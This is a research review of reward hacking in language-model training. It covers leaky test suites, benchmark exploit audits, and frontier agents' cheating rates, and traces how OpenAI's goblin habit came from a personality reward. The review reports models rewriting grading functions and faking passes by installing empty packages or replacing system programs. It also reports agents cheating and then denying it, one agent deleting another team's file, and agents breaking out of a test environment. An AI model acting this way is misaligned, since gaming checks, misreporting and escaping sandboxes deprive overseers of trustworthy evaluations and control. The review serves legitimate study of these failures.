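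In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether weak tests harm training. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks with each set of tests, using five random seeds and 400 steps. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. On held-out tasks, scored with the extended tests, the models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

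The weak tests inflated the reward but did little or no damage to the model. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of rewarded responses that were false positives did not grow during training, even after 800 steps. About half of these false positives were wrong programs. Most of the rest were flagged because the extended tests were faulty or stopped a slow program.

The untrained models also produced the same kinds of wrong output, so most of the wrong programs did not originate in training. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training could hardly have spread a single trick. By contrast, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that replaced the grading function rose from 0.09% to about 93% in 200 steps. The two experiments differ in model size and tasks as well as in the type of fault, and Zhang's result covers only models of up to 1.5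 billion parameters. Still, one would expect this contrast if training favours tricks that work on many tasks.

### Why a task-by-task audit can miss the harness

Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This audit took little compute and predicted well where false positives would earn reward. On the 77 tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2% on the other 173.

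The same audit would probably miss a harness that the model can alter. If 0.09% of responses contained the exploit, the 4,000 sampled solutions would include about four, most likely on four different tasks. Worse, a program that forces every test to pass would pass both sets of tests if the same harness ran them, so the audit would count it as correct. Adding more tests doesn't help for the same reason. (It has its own difficulties: in Rajan's attempt to repair weak tasks with tests written by a language model, 65 of 105 new tests failed on the correct solution.)

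Larger audits show how much the two approaches can differ. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, set three frontier models to attack 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 (16%) that they could pass without doing the work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined tasks from 168 benchmarks one by one for flaws of any kind. Four benchmarks appear both in an audit of individual tasks and in the Berkeley team's audit:

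| Benchmark | Tasks flagged individually | Tasks passed with one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 14 of 49 | At least 90% of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench | 13 of 89 | At least 90% of 89 |
| OSWorld | 60 of 369 | At least 90% of 369 |
| FrontierSWE | 4 of 17 | At least 90% of 17 |

The figures in the middle column come from Rajan, from Zhong and colleagues, and, for the last two rows, from the 168-benchmark audit's count of tasks with major flaws. The gap is partly due to what each auditor looked for and could see. Rajan asked for wrong patches to the software, not for attacks on the test runner. The attackers in Zhong and colleagues' audit saw only the task description, while the Berkeley agent could read the evaluator's code. Access to the code makes a large difference. On one GPU programming task, attackers without access missed an exploit in all 49 attempts, while attackers with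 access found it twice.

An audit of the harness has the opposite blind spot. Perfect isolation would not stop a single one of Rajan's wrong patches from passing.

Many tasks also allow several unrelated exploits. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which an agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display, or by replacing the program that lists the resolutions with one that prints the expected answer. Blocking one exploit leaves the others open, although the trick of replacing a system program recurs across many tasks.

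Zhong and colleagues propose sharing repairs across tasks. One model attacks each task, another patches the grader, and a legitimate solution must still pass. Repairs to shared code then go to every task that uses it. On KernelBench, where all tasks share a single harness, this process cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate as an attacker from 76% to 0% on the task used for evaluation. That task's grader had received repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks share only some standard test code, the attacker's success rate fell from 39% to 17%.

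### How often current models exploit their graders

In CAISI's logs from 2025, models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, and no other model in the comparison did so.

Reports from 2026 put the rates for newer models anywhere from almost zero to more than half:

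- In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported.
- A benchmark of agents with tools found exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% across 13 frontier models, according to Gupta and Joshi. Hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.
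- In December, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

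None of these figures is a rate of tampering with a test harness. Gray Swan's definition covers both interfering with the scorer and reaching a goal by harmful means. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. Cases outside such tests can be more serious. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

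The best models' low rates are encouraging for their users, but they are little help in predicting what would happen in further training with a faulty harness. Qwen3-4B's rate before training was 0.09%, lower than any of the non-zero rates above.

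## A reward tied to one personality prompt that changed answers everywhere

In the cases so far, tasks shared a program or a judge, but they can also share a style of prompt that has its own reward. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, used to offer a "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message, and OpenAI trained its models in that style with a dedicated reward. By the spring of 2026, the models were mentioning goblins even to people who had never chosen the personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company traced the habit to that reward.

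### From a verbal tic to a personality setting

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. This first investigation did not involve rewards. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, and no evaluation score had collapsed or training metric spiked.

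Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo reported complaints from some users that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI looked at ChatGPT's traffic by personality setting. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

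The prompt explains part of this, since it asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. But mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying them. The prompt also can't explain the third of the mentions that came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI turned to the rollouts from reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. It then looked at how the reward signals had scored the two groups. (Training can combine several signals, such as one for correctness and one for style.) For reward signal $k$ and dataset $d$, such a comparison can be written as

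$$u_{k,d}=\underset{\text{tasks in }d}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[\bar r_k(\text{with the word})-\bar r_k(\text{without it})\right]$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the average score that the signal gave to outputs for one task. OpenAI found that one signal stood out immediately, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Grouping by dataset alone would not have identified this signal. The personality reward favoured creatures in about three quarters of the datasets, so a chart with one line per dataset would probably have shown creature words rising in most of them. Even if one dataset had stood out, its label would have identified the source of its tasks rather than the signal that favoured creatures when scoring them.

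Holding the task fixed rules out the possibility that goblins just appear more often in tasks that score well anyway. Suppose half the tasks ask for fantasy stories and half ask about tax, and the personality reward gives every story 0.8 and every tax answer 0.4. Nearly all the goblins will be in the stories. If only a few stories have one, the outputs without goblins average about 0.6, so goblins would appear to add about 0.2 to the reward when the tasks are pooled, even though the difference within each task is zero. The within-task difference is also the one that matters for training with an algorithm like GRPO, which compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so high scores for all stories would not teach a model to add goblins to them.

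The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, because outputs with a goblin were probably more playful in other ways and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Rescoring each output with the goblin replaced by something dull would separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test.

The 76.2% also counts only the direction of the difference, which would be positive in about half the datasets by chance. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21). With 21 independent datasets, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about once in 75 tries, which is suggestive but not conclusive when several signals are under suspicion. The same percentage across many more datasets would be much stronger evidence.

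### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The personality reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Similar relative increases can differ greatly in absolute terms. To use invented rates, if mentions tripled from 4% to 12% of responses with the prompt, they might also triple from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. The second increase would be hard to see in a small sample, but 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses were produced without the prompt. A similar relative increase in both cases is what one would expect if training had changed parameters that the model uses with and without the prompt, which the next section examines.

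The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI used some of its models' rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Rewarding outputs that mentioned goblins made goblins more common in later rollouts. Some of those rollouts became fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Similarly, in the Countdown-Code experiment, a few cheating solutions in the fine-tuning data were enough to cause hacking later.

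OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to Codex's prompt. Grouping GPT-5.5's traffic by personality could not have revealed the source, because none of that traffic used the Nerdy personality.

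### A reward hack or a flawed reward?

OpenAI writes that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but it doesn't call the goblins a reward hack. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, does call them a reward hack. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase "specification gaming with leakage" for a narrow reward that favours a surface feature and also affects other contexts.

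Under the Nerdy prompt, a goblin metaphor arguably does what the task intended, since the prompt asked for playful language. The reward favored one way of being playful too strongly, which is better described as a flaw in the reward than as a hack, at least until the same creature appears in answer after answer. Without the Nerdy prompt, the goblins received no personality reward, so they were a side effect of training rather than a hack.

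Habits that spread beyond the prompts that rewarded them are harder to detect than the hacks in earlier sections. A false speedup or an empty answer that fools a judge raises the reward on the prompts where it appears. But a stray mention of a goblin in a tax answer may not change that answer's reward, so even a perfect breakdown of reward by prompt could miss the habit, which was visible in the text of the responses.

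OpenAI leaves out much of what outsiders would need to judge how strong the effect was. It doesn't describe how the personality reward worked or explain why it favoured creatures. It gives no figures for the size of the score difference, the other reward signals, or the share of training prompts that used the personality. It also doesn't report repeating the training without the reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the habit in GPT-5.5 came from the reward and how much from the fine-tuning data.

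### When a habit stays with its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question on small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. (This is not the group that tested master keys on judges.) They fine-tuned the models on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts. One of their training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

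On its own, training under a special prompt produced a habit that hardly spread. The result changed if the model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. Averaged over three special prompts, the rates were:

| Fine-tuning | Goblins under the special prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
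| No system prompt, then special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After the first stage, the rate under other prompts was already 46.4%. The second stage, which used only the special prompt, raised it to 68.0%. If large models behave the same way, the two routes in OpenAI's account would reinforce each other. Once fine-tuning data had put goblins into ordinary answers, the effects of further training under the Nerdy prompt would spread to other prompts more easily.

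Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts when the training prompt evokes a persona close to that default. They compared the model's internal activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Across four behaviours, the more these activations differed before training, the more the new behaviour was limited to its training prompt (average correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

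They also ran reinforcement learning on the LeetCode problems from the previous section, where a model can replace the function that grades it. They trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The trained model hacked in 49.8% of responses under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to hack. The hack could work under every prompt, so the experiment shows that hacking can carry over to new prompts, but not that a model will try a hack where it can't work. Adding a penalty for changes in how the model behaved with no system prompt cut hacking to at most 0.2% under all the prompts they tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

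*RL creates split personas*, an online essay, proposes another reason some habits stay confined to certain prompts. It argues that an environment with a loophole teaches a model that hacking is acceptable both in general and in situations like that one, and that training in other environments cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the specific one. This would fit the spread of the goblins if, as seems likely, little in the rest of OpenAI's training discouraged them. A habit that lowers reward elsewhere would be more likely to survive only on its own prompts, where an average across all prompts can hide it.

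### A hidden word that earns reward

Prime Intellect planted a habit on purpose. It trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts under rules such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas". A program scored the rules, and the model also earned reward if the text contained "silver", a word that the prompts never mentioned:

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{visible}}+w\,r_{\text{hidden}}$$

Here $w$ sets how much the hidden word counts. Within a run the word paid on every prompt, so these experiments can't show whether it would spread to prompts where it earns nothing. They do show which kinds of task let a hidden reward take over quickly. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed only how it scored the rules:

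| Visible score | How it developed | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

When every response gets the same visible score, only the hidden word distinguishes them, so it determines the whole update. This happens when the task is too hard or too easy. In the experiments with faulty judges, models hacked only on hard problems, but there a false positive earned no more than a correct answer. A style reward is added to the reward for a correct answer, so the model can still gain from it on easy tasks.

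Rare words also spread, but more slowly. In a separate test with a story about an ancient forest, "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of the untrained model's stories and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100. Prime Intellect's starting rates are all consistent with a sample of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared in only one, so the starting rates for the rarest words are rough.

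Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the story. The share of stories with "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and eight other words the team tracked shifted by more than five points. Rewarding "copper", which fits more easily into a forest story, had almost no such effect. A developer who doesn't know the rewarded word might therefore notice changes in other words, much as OpenAI's search for goblins turned up raccoons and pigeons.

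Prompt instructions were an unreliable defence during training. With no system message, the 1-billion-parameter model took 64 steps before most of its responses contained "silver". With a message telling it not to write about metals or metallic colours, it took 41. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same effect, taking 53 steps instead of 66. Prime Intellect suggests that naming the topic made related words more likely despite the "do not", but it gives only one figure per condition, so chance may account for some of the difference. One outside tester extended the set-up to goblins and got them to appear in unrelated contexts, though the company gives no numbers for this.

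### Hacks that pay on only half the prompts

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built six small environments where the prompt does decide whether a hack pays. In each one, the hack earns reward on half the prompts and nothing on the rest:

| Task | Hack | Prompts on which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | Repeat it more than once | Those that say "exactly one time" |
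| Add two numbers | Add words such as "indeed" or "actually" | Those with a sum above 1,000 |
| Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Those that don't specify an output format |
| Answer questions about objects | Add words such as "indeed" or "actually" | Questions about colour |
| Answer questions about cities | Add words such as "indeed" or "actually" | Questions about cities in the Americas |
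| Answer questions about objects for a given audience | Add words such as "wonderful" or "lovely" | Open questions, not true-or-false ones |

A log with one label per environment would mix prompts where the hack was rewarded with prompts where it wasn't, in all six environments. Ordinary GRPO taught SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, to hack at a high rate on the rewarded half. Ward and colleagues do not give separate hack rates for the other half. In the four environments where the hack is an extra word, one would expect some spread to those prompts, since adding the word there carries almost no penalty.

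Copying did spread in a variant of the sorting task. Normally, the prompts where copying earns nothing extra tell the model to reply with only the sorted list. In the variant, those prompts differed from the others only in that the largest number came first. The model did not learn to tell the two kinds apart. It copied the list on both and never learned to sort, even though copying earned little on half of the prompts.

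The environments also show the risk of penalising individual words. In the questions about objects, a monitor flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but missed "indeed". When Ward and colleagues penalised the flagged answers, the model switched to "indeed". OpenAI avoided this problem by removing the reward signal that favoured the goblins. If it had kept the signal and penalised only "goblin" and "gremlin", the model might have started mentioning trolls instead. Ward and colleagues' method leaves the reward unchanged but sends updates from flagged answers to a separate set of added parameters, which the researchers delete after training. On average this removed more of the hacking than penalties did, including forms that the monitor missed, though it often reduced performance on the real task somewhat.

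A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B and the Countdown-Code game, in which a model can edit the test that grades its arithmetic. When every prompt allowed this, two of three ordinary training runs collapsed, and the model's average score on a version it couldn't cheat fell far below its starting level. Ward and colleagues then changed half the prompts to state that the grader would ignore any edits to the test. The model kept learning arithmetic on those prompts, even if it hacked constantly on the others, and its score on the cheat-proof version ended up about as high as with any of the countermeasures. A developer who checked only that score would miss the hack, which would show up only in a separate check of the prompts that allow it. In a real training run those prompts aren't labeled, so somebody would first have to find them, for example by clustering.

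## An experiment on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer

Hacks differ in how many prompts they work on. Code that disables a test harness can earn reward on every task, whereas a wrong program that passes one task's weak tests earns reward only on that task. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) varied the fraction of prompts on which the grader accepts the same wrong response, which they call the response's universality. They kept the grader's error rate fixed. Their model is so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer instead of estimating it from samples.

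### Do models inherit hacks, or does training amplify them?

The experiment addresses a disagreement between earlier studies about how much harm a faulty grader does. In some, the harm is small and the model keeps making the errors it made before training, while in others, training turns a rare hack into the usual response.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that random grading errors did little harm. They trained Qwen3-8B on the Python exercises in MBPP and sometimes inverted the test results for all the responses to a prompt. With inversions 20% of the time, the final score was within one point of the score from training on correct results, although the confidence interval allows a loss of almost three points. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so at 20% the average training signal keeps its direction and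 60% of its strength. But they drew new errors each time a prompt was used, so no particular wrong program earned reward reliably. They note that this noise doesn't represent a grader's persistent errors. When they replaced the tests with a language-model judge, which can make such errors, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in a single run each.

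A theory from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, supports the same side. It uses $J$, which is one minus the grader's two error rates. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly, then under GRPO

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out, and errors in the grader only change how long that takes. The theory follows one prompt at a time and gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance.

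Zhang's experiment with weak tests is the main evidence that models inherit their errors. Zhang checked 11 persistent errors, and for 9 of them, the wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted errors in the untrained models as in the trained ones.

The Countdown-Code experiment, in which a few cheating examples grew into near-constant hacking, is on the other side, as are the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted in a checker. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) adds a controlled comparison on the logic benchmark where models often list labels instead of finding a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The researchers trained two copies of one model. The first copy's checker accepted a plain list of the eastbound trains. The second copy's checker renamed the trains before checking, which leaves a rule intact but makes a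 list useless. Partway through training, the first copy's reward began to rise above the score that the stricter checker would have given, and the gap kept widening. The gap stayed near zero for the second copy.

Gupta and Joshi resolve much of the disagreement by separating random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. This distinction explains the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found, but not why Zhang's results differ from those of Khalifa and colleagues, since both studied systematic false positives. Li and colleagues suggest that universality could explain this difference. Each wrong program in Zhang's study passed on only one task, while the edit to the test file in Countdown-Code worked on every task.

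### Sixty-four multiplications and 100 possible answers

Each prompt in the experiment asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, which makes 64 prompts. The model answers with two digits, so there are 100 possible answers, from 00 to 99. The checker accepts the right answer and, in the main experiment, one wrong answer per prompt, which Li and colleagues call a leak. They picked the leaks from the 69 answers that aren't right for any prompt.

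At universality 1/64, each prompt has its own leak, a wrong answer that the checker accepts. For example, the checker might accept 97 for 7 × 8 and 83 for 7 × 9. At universality 1/4, groups of 16 prompts share a leak, and at universality 1 the checker accepts 97 for all 64 prompts. Each checker accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each prompt, a false-positive rate of 1.0%. An audit that counts errors would find 64 in each checker and rate the checkers equally.

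The model is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters, about 1,300 times smaller than SmolLM2, the smallest language model in the earlier sections. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained it on target probabilities for each prompt. These targets made some products easy for the model and others nearly impossible. They also put 3% of the probability on the leak, to imitate traces of cheating in fine-tuning data. After this training, the model answered correctly 44.1% of the time.

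The main measurement is the hack fraction, which is the probability of the leak divided by the probability of any accepted answer, calculated for each prompt and then averaged over all 64. It started at 0.128.

Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. Most runs used exact probabilities instead of sampled responses, along with the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Li and colleagues tried five learning rates and reported the smallest one whose final reward came within 0.001 of the best, a choice a developer could also make without an oracle.

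### What would happen if training only filtered the answers

To tell whether training favours a leak, one needs to know what would happen if it didn't. The baseline comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They considered reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and showed that the best possible trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

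$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, as in Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO.

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time, gives the leak 10% of the time and gives rejected answers the other 50%. If the factor is 9, the new probabilities are 72%, 18% and 10%. The leak is now more common, but it still makes up a fifth of the accepted answers. Training of this kind filters the starting model's answers, so the hack fraction would stay at exactly 0.128. Li and colleagues therefore treat any change in that fraction as a departure from filtering.

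The choice of statistic matters here. It would be natural to pool all the prompts and ask what share of the accepted responses are hacks. That share can rise under pure filtering, as two invented prompts show:

| Prompt | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Hacks among its accepted answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 5% |
| Hard | 10% | 100% | 50% |

Before training, hacks make up 9.5% of the accepted responses to the two prompts combined, because most accepted responses come from the easy prompt. After training, both prompts contribute equally and hacks make up 27.5%, although the share within each prompt has not changed. The pooled share is the average of the prompts' shares, weighted by pass rate, and training adds the most weight to hard prompts, where hacks tend to make up more of the accepted responses. In the multiplication task, filtering alone would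 raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

A developer can't conclude from a rise in the pooled share that training favours hacks. Zhang's false-positive share was also pooled across tasks, but it stayed flat, and Zhang found almost no growth within individual tasks either.

### How other prompts push an answer up or down

Actual training differs from the filter because it takes many small steps on weights that all the prompts share. For example, if the grader accepts two answers to a single prompt, ordinary gradient steps favour the one that is already more likely, so a right answer at 40% pulls further ahead of a leak at 10%, regardless of universality.

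Updates on other prompts cause the second departure. Suppose the checker accepts 97 for 7 × 8 but rejects it for 6 × 9. When the model answers 97 to 7 × 8, the update makes 97 more likely there and, through the shared weights, somewhat more likely for 6 × 9. Answering 97 to 6 × 9 has the opposite effect, making 97 less likely there and somewhat less likely for 7 × 8. Each prompt's influence depends on how often the model gives the answer there and how strongly the update carries over.

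Li and colleagues put the two together in a weight. For a wrong answer $h$, the weight of prompt $x'$ in what happens at prompt $x$ is

$$w_{x'}=K_{xx'}\,\pi(h\mid x')$$

where $\pi(h\mid x')$ is the probability that the model answers $h$ to $x'$. The factor $K_{xx'}$ measures how much a small update that makes $h$ more likely at $x'$ also makes it more likely at $x$. (It is the inner product of the gradients of $\log\pi(h\mid x)$ and $\log\pi(h\mid x')$.) If $U$ is the set of prompts on which the checker accepts $h$, the effective universality is the share of the total weight that falls on them:

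$$u_{\text{eff}}(x,h)=\frac{\sum_{x'\in U}w_{x'}}{\sum_{x'}w_{x'}}$$

This equals plain universality only if the model is equally likely to give $h$ on every prompt and the updates carry over equally between all prompts.

Let $\bar V$ be the pass rate. The advantage of an accepted answer, before any division by the standard deviation, is its reward minus the average, or $1-\bar V$, and that of a rejected answer is $-\bar V$. Weighting the two by the shares of accepting and rejecting prompts gives the net push:

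$$u_{\text{eff}}(1-\bar V)-(1-u_{\text{eff}})\bar V=u_{\text{eff}}-\bar V$$

The answer becomes more likely if its effective universality is above the pass rate and less likely if it is below. For example:

| Weighted probability on accepting prompts | Push at a pass rate of 0.6 | Push at a pass rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 30% | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The first answer rises early in training and falls once the pass rate overtakes it, while the second falls throughout. Only an answer with all its weight on prompts that accept it keeps rising until the model passes every prompt.

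The condition depends on the model's own habits but not on the checker's false-positive rate. The actual push is $u_{\text{eff}}-\bar V$ multiplied by the total weight, which is close to zero for an answer the model almost never gives, so high universality is not enough to produce a hack. This fits Countdown-Code, where most models trained directly with reinforcement learning never learned to hack.

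The threshold describes only how a wrong string on one prompt affects the same string on another. It assumes that every prompt has the same pass rate, and that learning one product's right answer doesn't help with the others. A leak can also become more likely while its odds against the right answer fall, because training makes the right answer more likely too. Li and colleagues compared the formula with the exact effect of other prompts on those odds. It predicted the direction correctly for 93% of 28 averages taken during training, but for only 70% of 672 individual prompts. The part of the effect it leaves out is about as large as the part it describes, so it can suggest a direction but not how far a hack will spread.

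### Hacking rose with universality

With the learning rate chosen by reward, the main experiment gave these results:

| | Starting model | Trained, universality 1/64 | Trained, universality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack fraction | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| Right answers | 44.1% | 97.4% | 84.0% |

Training almost eliminated the leaks that worked on one prompt each, but not the leak that worked on every prompt. This difference between the two trained models is better supported than the apparent rise from 0.128 to 0.160 at universality 1. The ten seeds there ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 is below the starting value. Without the run that ended at 0.56, the mean would also be about 0.11.

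Other training settings produced clear amplification. The table gives the change in hack fraction from the starting model:

| Method | Learning rate | Change at universality 1/64 | Change at universality 1 | Seeds with a rise at universality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
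| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 3 of 10 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 10 of 10 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |
| Plain gradient steps | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | 10 of 10 |

Sampled GRPO, which drew eight responses per prompt, is the closest of these methods to how developers train language models. With the learning rate chosen by reward, the hack fraction rose by 0.663 on average when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer (universality 1). The change crossed zero at a universality of 0.27, so the hack fraction stayed roughly the same when about 17 of the 64 prompts shared the leak.

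At every learning rate where training converged, hacking ended higher when universality was high than when it was low. Whether a leak became more or less common than in the starting model depended on the learning rate. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, even leaks that worked on a single prompt became more common in all ten seeds, and accuracy at that universality was only 27.5%. Training therefore suppressed narrow leaks only when its steps were small enough.

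With plain gradient steps, the leak at universality 1 completely displaced the right answer, and accuracy fell to zero. As the model moved towards the leak, more and more of its wrong answers were the one that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate on its own responses approached 100%. A theory of random errors would instead predict almost normal learning, because the checker never rejected a right answer and accepted only one wrong answer in 99, so $J$ starts at about 0.99 if all wrong answers count equally.

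In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues varied universality from 1/8 to 1 and the false-positive rate from 1% to 8%. Universality accounted for 43% of the variation in how the leak's odds changed relative to the right answer, and the false-positive rate accounted for 12%.

To confirm that the shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the starting model and trained it on that prompt alone. Each doubling of universality had added 0.021 to the hack fraction of the shared model. With separate copies, it added only 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from zero. At universality 1, the copies kept an accuracy of 95.9%.

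At universality 1/64, sharing reduced the typical odds of a leak against the right answer to about 37% of what they were with separate copies, but at universality 1 it multiplied them by about eight.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model pulls training back towards the filter, which doesn't always help. At universality 1/64, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value instead of letting training suppress the hack, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

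### Where the model makes the mistake

In the runs above, the supervised stage had taught the model each leak mainly on the prompts where the checker would accept it, so the checker's faults and the model's habits changed together. To separate them, Li and colleagues prepared one starting model per seed that was about equally likely to give a particular wrong answer on every prompt. They then varied only which prompts the checker accepted that answer on.

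With the shared model, the hack fraction no longer rose gradually with universality. At every universality below 1, including 1/2, this model suppressed the wrong answer more than a model with separate parameters for each prompt did. At universality 1, where every prompt accepted the wrong answer, the average change in the hack fraction was too small to distinguish from zero, but at the next higher learning rate the hack fraction rose by 0.439.

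The difference fits the idea of effective universality. A simplified version, which ignores how strongly updates carry over and counts only the model's probabilities, gives these values for the two kinds of starting model:

| Universality | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the leak mainly where the checker accepts it | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Model gives the leak equally everywhere | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

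At universality 1/4, the leak is accepted a quarter of the time if a model gives it everywhere, and about two thirds of the time if the model gives it mainly where it works.

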